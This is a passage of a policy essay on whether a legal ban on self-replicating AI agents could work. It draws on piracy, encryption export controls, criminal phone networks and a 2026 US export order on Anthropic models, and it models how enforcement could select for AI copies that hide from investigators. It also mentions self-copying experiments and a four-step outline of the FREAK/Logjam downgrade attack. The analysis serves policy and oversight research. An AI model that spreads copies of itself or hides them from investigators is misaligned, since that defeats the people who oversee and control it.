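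Piracy has grown again since then. MUSO, a British company that tracks it, counted about 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024. One likely reason is that studios have split their films and series among competing services, so viewers need several subscriptions to see what one or two used to offer. To keep piracy down, legal services have to stay attractive and the threat of punishment has to stay credible.

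### Songs and model weights

AI weights already spread through the same networks. Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted the weights as a torrent. Meta could ask websites to remove them but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

Most people nevertheless get open-weight models from a few convenient sites, above all Hugging Face, where some of the agents in Palisade's experiment also found their copies. The British results suggest that removing a model from all the main sites at once would reduce ordinary use, even if torrents remained. It would probably do less to stop an AI agent, because software can keep trying hundreds of sources, whereas people give up on piracy when finding a working site they trust takes too much effort.

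A replication ban would also threaten a different group with punishment. The Swedish and French laws affected ordinary listeners, many of whom stopped sharing files at the first sign of legal risk. The ban might similarly deter hobbyists and careless companies. But someone who releases an AI worm is already committing a serious crime and has less reason to fear another law. A legal service would not tempt that person as Spotify tempted music pirates, although licensed copying might satisfy people with lawful uses.

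A pirated song plays on any phone, but a weights file is useless without a computer powerful enough to run it. This difference is more encouraging for supporters of a ban, because authorities that cannot stop the file from spreading may still be able to find or cut off some of the machines. None of the file-sharing studies can show how well this would work, because nobody had a reason to try it with music and films.

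Partial success also helps less against software that copies itself, because the remaining copies can soon replace those removed. Record companies, by contrast, benefit from every listener who gives up piracy, even if the songs stay online.

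## How restricted code crosses borders: the export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the US State Department classed most encryption as a munition, so anyone who wanted to export it needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. Officials feared that if strong encryption spread abroad, American intelligence agencies and police would be unable to read messages they intercepted.

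The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that no statute restricted the encryption Americans used within the country. But software companies said that making separate products for domestic and foreign customers was impractical, so the export rules affected Americans too.

The rules depended mainly on key length, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a message encrypted by the Netscape web browser with a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

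### Getting the code out

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email with much longer keys. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. In 1993 US customs officials began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people around the world were using PGP.

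The rules also left a large gap by covering software on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. In 1995, MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a newer release, corrected the scanning errors and turned the text back into a working program. The work took about 70 people more than 1,000 hours.

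AI weights would be harder to print than encryption code. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would fill 5.4 million pages at 5,000 characters a page. But nobody would need to print it, since anyone who has the file can share it as a torrent.

Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption. In a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. They judged these products to be, on average, comparable in quality to American ones.

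These numbers are less impressive than they look. Hoffman and colleagues could identify strong encryption in at least 167 of the products, or about a fifth. They counted products without measuring how many people used them. A lobby group that opposed the controls paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold PGP. Much of the growth would have happened without the controls, because internet use was rising quickly.

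The survey's best evidence of displacement is one German company, Brokat, which entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within four years it had half the European market. Encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of banking software as well as encryption. The example comes from a 1998 report by a US government advisory group, which also found that the controls were not the only reason firms succeeded or failed.

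Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in 2016, when American officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. They found 865 products worldwide, 546 of them, nearly two-thirds, from outside the United States. The count shows how many alternatives customers would have if one country weakened its own products, but it cannot show that controls drive developers abroad, because the main controls had been gone for sixteen years.

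### Code as speech, and the retreat of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 and called the licensing rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning they made people get permission before speaking. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech.

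According to the Congressional Research Service, such cases generally depended on whether the judges saw code mainly as a way of expressing ideas or as a working device. Model weights would probably have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. His argument would be weaker still against a law that banned only autonomous replication and left people free to publish.

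Meanwhile, the government tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping a way to decrypt it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to listen could combine the halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could keep the chip's strong encryption while defeating the feature that gave police access. The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government bought the telephones.

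After Clipper failed, the administration used export licences to promote key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can demand. It dropped the key recovery condition in stages.

| Date | What American companies could export under the eased rules |
|---|---|
| October 1996 | Keys of any length with key recovery; 56-bit keys without it if the maker promised to develop a recovery system within two years |
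| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise; keys of any length to American companies' subsidiaries and to certain industries, such as insurance |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most customers outside seven countries that the US accused of sponsoring terrorism |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says officials still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

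### What the controls achieved

Anyone abroad who was determined to have strong encryption in 1997 could get it, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The international versions of Netscape and Internet Explorer used 40-bit keys. An Australian programmer offered Fortify, a free add-on that restored Netscape's full strength, but users had to know they needed it.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving security. It also found that customers had no way to judge a product's strength, so they sometimes chose foreign products that were less secure than advertised. The controls restricted only a few American companies and could not stop Zimmermann's program, but they could still affect ordinary users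 everywhere.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years, though how much of the delay they caused is uncertain, because many websites would have gone without encryption anyway to save money and effort. Nor can anyone judge from public evidence how much intelligence the United States gained. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 1996 that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. But it recommended relaxing the controls only gradually, which suggests its members saw some value in delay.

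Part of the cost appeared fifteen years later. To work with the exported browsers of the 1990s, web servers supported weak "export-grade" modes, and many operators never turned them off. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force modern browsers back into those modes:

1. The attacker gets between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network.
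2. The browser asks for a strong connection, but the attacker alters the request so that the server offers a weak, export-grade key.
3. A flaw in the browser (FREAK) or in the connection rules themselves (Logjam) leads the browser to accept it.
4. The attacker breaks the weak key and can then read or change what passes between the two.

Breaking one key for FREAK took less than eight hours and about $100 of rented computing. Logjam initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. David Adrian and colleagues described it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). After a week of preparation for one widely used set of parameters, they could break individual connections in about a minute. It is unknown how much harm criminals or spies did with either flaw.

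A ban can cause harm even without a black market. In this case, the government made companies build a weakness into ordinary products, and the weakness outlasted the policy. A replication ban could repeat the mistake if it required AI software to include a remote shutdown channel, which an attacker could also find and use, but it would not create that risk if it only forbade copying.

### Phones made for criminals

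Something like an underground industry did eventually develop around encryption, although no ban created it. In the 2010s, several companies sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, mostly to criminals. An EncroChat phone cost about €1,000, plus €1,500 for each six months of service, even though anyone could download Signal, a well-regarded encrypted messaging app, for free.

EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users, ran on servers in France. In spring 2020 French police, working with Dutch colleagues, used those servers to install malware that copied messages directly from the phones, so they did not have to break the encryption. By June 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted 6,558 resulting arrests worldwide.

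Many customers moved to a rival, Sky ECC. Belgian, French and Dutch police were soon reading messages there as well, and they acted against it openly in March 2021. ANOM gained customers next. The FBI had been running it secretly with an informant's help, and the police received a copy of every message. ANOM had about 3,000 active users before Sky ECC closed and about 9,000 three months later, when police in many countries made more than 800 arrests. The customers had changed suppliers, as the theory of displacement predicts, and had ended up under closer surveillance than before.

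Police could do this because the phones depended on a central company for messaging and updates. PGP did not, so a copy kept working whatever happened to Zimmermann. If people who wanted illegal AI copies bought them from a few specialist hosting services, police could infiltrate those services or set up their own. They would have much more trouble catching someone who ran a downloaded model on hijacked machines without paying a supplier.

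The advantage may also be temporary. When police closed a smaller service called Ghost in 2024, Europol said that earlier operations had fragmented the market and that criminals were turning to less established or custom-built tools.

### AI models as exports

The Commerce Department took over commercial encryption controls from the State Department in 1996, and in January 2025 it issued similar controls for AI. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and users. The rule exempted open-weight models.

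The rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the formal repeal, which covered the category for model weights, took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether a licence requirement can keep weights inside a country.

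The department's next attempt did take effect. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful models. Mythos was available only to selected users, while Fable was a version with more safeguards for the general public. According to S&P Global (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

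Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other departments had not reviewed it, because the law did not require them to.

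The order lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

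The R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a model offered over the internet has none. The institute is right that a provider cannot easily check users' nationality or stop an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. But Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the order cut off access worldwide within hours, which the encryption controls never came close to doing with PGP. The order could shut out foreigners only by shutting out Americans too, including people who used the models to find and fix security flaws.

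The institute also warned that the episode would encourage other countries to build their own models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers drew that conclusion and called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Brokat's success shows that such displacement can happen, but 18 days was too short to measure it here.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment abroad of models containing those technologies, but would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that developers have already released publicly, so it would not restrict the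 published Qwen and GLM models used in the self-copying experiments.

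## When enforcement selects for concealment

American export controls on encryption burdened companies that were easy to find, such as Netscape, but barely affected a free program like PGP. A replication ban might likewise favor AI copies that are hard to find.

The general worry that selection could give AI systems traits nobody wanted comes largely from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Natural selection acts on any population that meets these conditions, whether or not it is alive. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught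 breaking it. The second group of agents tends to do better because it has more options, and other companies then copy those agents.

Hendrycks was writing about competition between companies and between armies. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) applies similar reasoning to attempts at control. It says that controlling an evolving AI, "unless 100% efficient", will select for the ability to get around the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the passage in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

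When Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023) criticized it for containing only verbal arguments and asked for a model. Even a very simple model of concealment is useful, and it suggests that control can be effective at levels far below 100%.

### Two kinds of copy

Suppose that some copies of an AI system are visible to investigators and others are well hidden. Visible copies multiply at a rate *v* per day. Hidden ones multiply at a lower rate *h*, because staying hidden limits what they can do. Enforcement removes visible copies at a rate *e* and hidden copies at *k* × *e*, where *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.25, investigators find hidden copies a quarter as fast as visible ones. The net growth rates are

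visible copies: *v* − *e*

hidden copies: *h* − *k* × *e*

Hidden copies outgrow visible ones when the second rate is higher than the first, which happens when

*e* > (*v* − *h*) / (1 − *k*)

The top of the fraction is the growth that a copy gives up by hiding, and the bottom is the protection it gets in return. Hidden copies start to die out when enforcement removes them faster than they multiply, which happens when

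*e* > *h* / *k*

Between these two thresholds, hidden copies increase in number and outgrow visible ones. This range exists only if the first threshold is lower than the second, which simplifies to *h* > *k* × *v*. Hiding must therefore reduce the risk of removal by a larger proportion than it reduces growth.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI copies, so the numbers are illustrative. Let *v* be 0.20, *h* be 0.08 and *k* be 0.25. A visible copy then makes a new one every 5 days on average, and a hidden copy every 12.5 days. Hidden copies outgrow visible ones when *e* is above 0.16, visible copies die out above 0.20, and all copies die out above 0.32. The table starts with 990 visible copies and 10 hidden ones.

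| Removal rate *e* (per day) | Visible copies after 60 days | Hidden copies after 60 days | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161 million | 1,215 | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 399,000 | 271 | 0.07% |
| 0.18 | 3,287 | 82 | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 49 | 29 | 37% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3 | Nearly all, but dying out |

Partial enforcement gives the worst mix of visible and hidden copies. At a removal rate of 0.25, the visible copies would die out within 180 days, while the hidden ones would slowly multiply to about 233. An authority that counted only visible copies would report complete success, and might cut its budget when it needed to remove copies faster.

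Each increase in enforcement raises the share of copies that are hidden but lowers their number. Hidden copies double about every 9 days without enforcement and about every 40 days at a removal rate of 0.25. Selection alone therefore does not make the ban backfire.

Müller and colleagues are also too pessimistic about what control requires. The authorities can eliminate the hidden copies without finding every one immediately, as long as they find each one, on average, before it has made one successor, which here means within 12.5 days.

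Getting better at detecting hidden copies helps more than stepping up the same kind of enforcement. If investigators learned to find hidden copies 40% as fast as visible ones, all three thresholds would equal 0.20. The dangerous range would disappear, and the removal rate needed to eliminate all copies would fall by more than a third. Securing the machines that copies spread to also helps, because it slows both visible and hidden copies without anyone having to find them.

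### Antibiotics and ivory

Bacteria provide a close parallel. A mutation that protects a bacterium from an antibiotic often slows its growth, so susceptible bacteria outgrow resistant ones when no antibiotic is present. Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, measured how much antibiotic it takes to reverse this. They grew resistant and susceptible bacteria that were otherwise almost identical together for up to 80 generations at various doses, and counted each type by its fluorescent marker.

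Resistant bacteria outcompeted susceptible ones at antibiotic doses well below the dose that stops the susceptible ones from growing. A quarter of that dose was enough with streptomycin, a hundredth with tetracycline, and between a tenth and 1/230 with ciprofloxacin, depending on the mutation. *Pervasive Selection for Clinically Relevant Resistance and Media Adaptive Mutations* later reported selection at 1/2,000 of the growth-stopping dose for two other drugs.

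The model's three thresholds correspond to the dose at which resistant bacteria start to gain an advantage over susceptible ones, the dose that stops susceptible bacteria and the dose that stops resistant ones. Researchers call the range between the last two doses the mutant selection window, according to *Need for standardization in sub-lethal antibiotics research*. Gullberg and colleagues showed that selection for resistance begins at doses well below this window.

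Even weak enforcement selects for concealment when hiding barely slows a copy's growth. In the worked example, hiding slows growth by 60%, so hidden copies take the lead only at a removal rate of 0.16, four-fifths of the rate that eliminates visible copies. If hiding slowed growth by only 5%, hidden copies would take the lead at about 0.013, and eliminating them would take a removal rate of 0.76. Gullberg and colleagues likewise found that the lowest dose that selected for resistance depended heavily on how much resistance slowed growth, and little on how strong the resistance was.

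Low doses don't always select for resistance, however. In *Evolution of antibiotic resistance at low antibiotic concentrations*, Stanton, Murray and colleagues (2020) found that macrolide antibiotics selected for a resistance gene only at 10 to 100 times the levels measured in the environment. Ciprofloxacin selected for resistance at about the levels already found there. Researchers would likewise have to measure whether a given level of enforcement selects for concealment.

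During Mozambique's civil war of 1977–1992, both sides killed elephants for ivory in Gorongosa National Park. Some females there never grew tusks, so poachers had less reason to shoot them. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses old video footage and recent sightings to estimate that the tuskless share of females rose from 18.5% before the war to 50.9% among the survivors. It also estimates that tuskless females were about five times as likely to survive as tusked ones, and its simulations practically rule out chance as the cause of the increase.

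Over roughly the same period, the park's elephant population fell from 2,542 to 242. If half the elephants were female in both years, the number of tuskless females fell from about 235 to about 62. Poaching nearly tripled the tuskless share of the female population, but it cut their number by almost three-quarters and left tuskless elephants worse off than they would have been without it.

Tusklessness became less common after the war, but 33% of females born then still had no tusks, well above the pre-war share. Campbell-Staton and colleagues infer that a tuskless mother passes the trait to about half her daughters, and that sons who inherit it die before birth. A trait that protects against one threat can be harmful in other ways, and hidden AI copies might similarly become less common if enforcement eased.

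### How removing visible copies could help hidden ones

Enforcement could still increase the number of hidden copies in at least two ways. The more obvious is that operators who lose a visible copy replace it with a hidden one. At a removal rate of 0.25, the number of hidden copies would exceed the 1,215 expected without enforcement if more than about 12% of removed copies came back as hidden ones within the 60 days. That seems possible if most operators are criminals, but unlikely if most are hobbyists who give up after a warning. Even then, the total would be tiny compared with the 161 million visible copies that would exist without enforcement.

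The copies would run out of machines long before they numbered 161 million, so they would have to compete for them. Suppose visible and hidden copies need the same vulnerable machines, and both spread more slowly as those machines fill up. Visible copies take most of the machines first, so removing them makes room for hidden ones.

Doctors face a similar problem with drug resistance. Susceptible cells compete with resistant ones, so a treatment that kills all the susceptible cells can remove the only thing holding the resistant ones back. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* compares aggressive treatment with containment, which aims to keep a tumour or infection in check without eliminating it. Farmers have found that containing pests can slow the spread of resistance to pesticides. The paper concludes that containment would help some patients, but that in other cases aggressive treatment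 would work for longer, even if it eventually failed.

Adding competition to the model makes weak enforcement look worse. With the same growth and detection rates, hidden copies eventually replace visible ones at any removal rate between 0 and 0.32 a day. If the authorities removed visible copies at only 0.04 a day, hidden copies would end up on 87.5% of the vulnerable machines. Without any removal, copies would fill all the machines, and nearly all of them would be visible. Enforcement would therefore prevent only an eighth of the copies, and it would backfire if a hidden copy did more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a visible one. At a removal rate of 0.25 a day, hidden copies would end up on about 22% of the machines, and enforcement would backfire only if each did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a visible one.

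This is the best case for the critics, but it assumes that nobody would remove copies without a ban. Owners and security companies already clean infected machines. If they removed visible copies at 0.04 a day without a ban, hidden copies would still eventually take over from visible ones, though the number of hidden copies would at first double only about every four months. A ban that raised the removal rate to 0.25 a day would make this happen sooner, but would leave about a quarter as many copies in the end.

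Competition between visible and hidden copies also matters little early in an outbreak, when most vulnerable machines are still unoccupied, so leaving visible copies alone at that stage would barely hold back hidden ones.

### An exact copy has no mutations

Gullberg and colleagues also grew 20 populations of *Salmonella* that started without resistance, at a quarter of the streptomycin dose that would stop their growth. After 400 generations, all 20 contained bacteria that could grow at more than eight times the dose that would have stopped their ancestors. Some of the small errors the bacteria made in copying their DNA had made them resistant.

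A weights file normally copies without errors, so every copy has the same weights and selection has no differences to act on. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model which reproduces by copying its weights file therefore cannot evolve, however many copies it makes.

Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, also tested what happens when copying does introduce errors. He built tiny language models that each wrote a program to copy the model's weights with small random changes. The program also contained a controller for a simple game of catching or avoiding falling blocks, and models with better controllers left more offspring.

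He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Average accuracy at the game rose from 50% to only 57–60%. Most random changes that had any effect damaged the copying program, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve populations survived at that rate because a chance change in each had disabled the line of code that altered the weights. Models that copied themselves exactly had more working descendants, so they took over and their populations stopped evolving.

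Evolution worked better when Hintze rebuilt tiny models from scratch in every generation and confined most of the variation to the controller. One lineage played the game perfectly after 107 steps. But this method takes a lot of computing time for more capable models. Hintze used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, to train a newly built copy. After two days on a data-centre processor, the copy had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Producing 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

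An AI model that can break into computers is therefore unlikely to become better hidden through random copying errors. But enforcement can select for concealment without such errors if some copies are already hidden and others visible, because exact copying ensures that each copy's descendants stay the same. Tusklessness spread among Gorongosa's elephants in the same way, since the trait existed there before the war.

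Many open-weight models are already in circulation, in many modified versions and with different software around them. If some of these are harder to find than others, enforcement will remove more of the easily found ones, and the better-hidden ones will make up a growing share of those left. This selection ends once the best-hidden existing version has replaced the rest, because exact copying cannot produce a better-hidden one.

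### Changes that people and agents make

People can still create new versions. A criminal who loses a network of copies to the police can change the software before releasing it again, and policing then selects among the different versions.

Boudry objects to describing this as natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich distinguish domesticated AI, whose reproduction people control, from AI that has "gone feral" and reproduces without supervision. An AI that criminals modify for their own purposes is still domesticated, and the harm comes from the criminals' intentions. Müller and colleagues reply that when anyone can copy and modify open-weight models, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm.

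The dispute matters for enforcement mainly because the authorities can arrest a person who keeps improving concealed software, or deter others from trying, but cannot arrest or deter copies that change on their own. People also learn from failure and can make several useful changes at once, so they may adapt faster than bacteria.

AI agents could also change from one copy to the next, because their instructions and software can differ even when the weights do not. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies. The notes were about installation, not concealment, but they were a form of inherited variation that Hintze's point about weights does not cover. He also leaves open whether a model could copy its weights and then train the copy further on material that it passes down. Nobody has tested this as a way of evolving.

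Changes like these could spread much faster than random errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three mathematical models of evolution. In the first, variation is blind. In the second, descendants inherit what their parents learned, and in the third, the system also generates and chooses its own variants. If learning is effective enough, each system adapts faster than the one before. The result is theoretical, and how well it fits real agents depends on whether they can tell which of their changes helped. That may be hard, because a copy that investigators have removed can't report what gave it away.

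The number of copies also matters. Gullberg and colleagues calculate that when mutants are rare and the population is small, the wait for the first successful mutant accounts for most of the time resistance takes to spread. If one AI copy in 100,000 produced a better-hidden version in each generation, a population of 1,000 would take about 100 generations to produce the first, while a population of a million would produce ten in every generation. A ban that kept the population small would therefore slow the appearance of better-hidden versions, even if enforcement favoured them once they appeared.

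This may be why the people who warn about selection for concealment mostly support tight controls. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, he and his co-authors want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they accept that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution, but say it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Boudry thinks an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, is more likely than a catastrophe, but he agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal.

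Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment has become capable of evolving. Enforcement agencies also need to measure several things, most of all *k*. To estimate it, they could plant harmless test programs, some easy to find and some difficult, on networks whose owners had agreed, and time how long investigators took to find each one. If the difficult ones took four times as long, *k* would be 0.25.

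## Whether bans leave a technology to the least scrupulous

Enforcement can change who runs AI copies as well as how well the copies hide. If law-abiding operators leave first, the less scrupulous ones remain. This is called adverse selection in insurance, where healthy customers tend to cancel first when premiums rise, leaving the insurer with the people most likely to make a claim.

Suppose 100 operators run self-copying AI systems, and 10 of them are unscrupulous, meaning they don't care whom they harm. After a ban, 81 of the other 90 stop, but only 3 of the 10 unscrupulous ones do.

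| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrupulous operators | 10 | 7 |
| Other operators | 90 | 9 |
| Unscrupulous share | 10% | 44% |

A critic could truthfully say that the unscrupulous share had more than quadrupled. But there would also be three fewer unscrupulous operators than before.

If a ban leads three of ten unscrupulous operators to quit, the group grows only if more than three newcomers join it, perhaps because scarcity has made the trade more profitable. Without newcomers, the remaining seven could still do more harm than the original ten if the lawful operators had been holding them back, but each would have to do about 43% more than before just to make up for the three who left. Hardly anyone doubts that honest people are more likely to obey a ban. The dispute is about whether enough newcomers would join and whether lawful operators had been restraining the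 others.

### Profits and violence in illegal markets

A shortage can make an illegal trade more lucrative if buyers cut back only a little. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, cites an estimate that a 1% rise in the price of cocaine reduces purchases by only about 0.5%. If enforcement raised the price by 20%, purchases would fall by about 10%, and buyers would spend about 8% more in total (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08). Sellers' profits would rise as long as their costs rose by less than this extra spending.

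Castillo and Kronick (2020) build a model on this idea in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*. Seizing drugs can raise traffickers' profits, which gives them more to fight over, and killing gang leaders makes the remaining bosses short-sighted. In the model, the only way for a government to reduce violence without increasing the drug supply is to go after the most violent traffickers.

American bootlegging attracted newcomers. Johnny Torrio, who ran brothels and gambling houses in Chicago, moved into brewing after 1920 with a partner from a family of legal brewers. His deputy Al Capone took over the business in 1925. Many other newcomers made small amounts of liquor at home and never shot anyone, which may be one reason Owens found no average rise in murder under alcohol bans. The number of newcomers is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

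Mexico provides better evidence on violence. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), began sending troops against drug traffickers, and mayors from his party were more likely to help. Dell compared municipalities where PAN candidates narrowly won the mayor's office in 2007–2008 with those where they narrowly lost. Chance largely decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. She found no significant differences on 25 measures such as income and population. Her main sample contained 152 municipalities where the margin was five percentage points or less.

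Mexican municipalities had 27–33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people after a PAN mayor took office than after another party won. Over 85% of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing one another. Dell concludes that rivals were trying to seize territory from gangs that the crackdown had weakened. The rivals ran little risk of punishment, because fewer than 20% of homicides in Mexico led to an arrest.

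Here, removing one group did free others to do more harm, but the group that had restrained them was a dominant gang, not a lawful business. Major trafficking organisations also increased from 6 in 2007 to 16 by 2011, as existing ones split over leadership. Drugs were illegal in Mexico throughout, so these results concern a crackdown on an existing illegal market and are weaker evidence of what happens when a government first bans something.

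Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, tested whether scarcity itself leads to violence. They compared monthly cocaine seizures in Colombia with killings in Mexico, which lies on the route to the United States. Colombian seizures should affect Mexican gangs mainly by making cocaine scarcer, whereas a seizure in Mexico also weakens the gang that loses the drugs.

Three economists found that killings in Mexico rose in the months when Colombia seized more cocaine. The effect appeared only in municipalities where at least two cartels operated, and it was larger near the US border. In their Cato Institute summary of the research, they estimate that the fall in Colombian supply between 2006 and 2009 explains 10–14% of the rise in Mexico's homicide rate in those years.

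The theory holds only if traffickers' revenue rose, which is less certain than the rise in killings. Colombia's net cocaine supply fell by 62%, from 522 to 200 tonnes a year. The American price of a pure gram rose by about 37% in small purchases and 70% in larger ones. At those prices, total spending would have risen only if sales fell by less than about 27% or 41% respectively. Cocaine from Peru and Bolivia may have filled enough of the gap for revenue to rise, but the Colombian figures alone would imply that the trade earned less.

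Both Mexican studies suggest that a ban can increase harm when criminals compete for something valuable and courts rarely punish them for fighting over it. Most of the additional harm came from people who were already in the trade, and neither study found that outsiders had rushed into it.

### A government that cheated

A government that breaks a treaty is a more serious problem than a gang, because it can pay thousands of scientists. In November 1969 the United States announced it was giving up biological weapons, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep such weapons. A British draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

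*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40–50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the workforce at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat.

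Biological weapons are a very clear example of the adverse selection that critics of bans describe. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, writes that only two countries are known to have developed sophisticated weapons able to cause mass casualties over large areas, presumably the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States ended its programme while the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own, leaving one large programme instead of two.

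It is harder to show that the ban caused the expansion. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and its leaders decided to enlarge it before anyone had signed the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes several other motives. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov probably promoted genetic engineering as a weapon because leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. Military planners also wanted to match American technology.

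Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were still cheating. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB had briefed them about a secret American programme. When a Soviet delegation visited a former US weapons site in 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial. A US disinformation campaign used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert programme continued, though Leitenberg concludes that this did not affect their decision.

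If officials believed this, they were competing with an American programme that did not exist rather than taking advantage of American restraint. Inspections might have reassured them and made their own cheating riskier. Without inspections, Western governments had little idea how large the Soviet programme was until the director of a major laboratory defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

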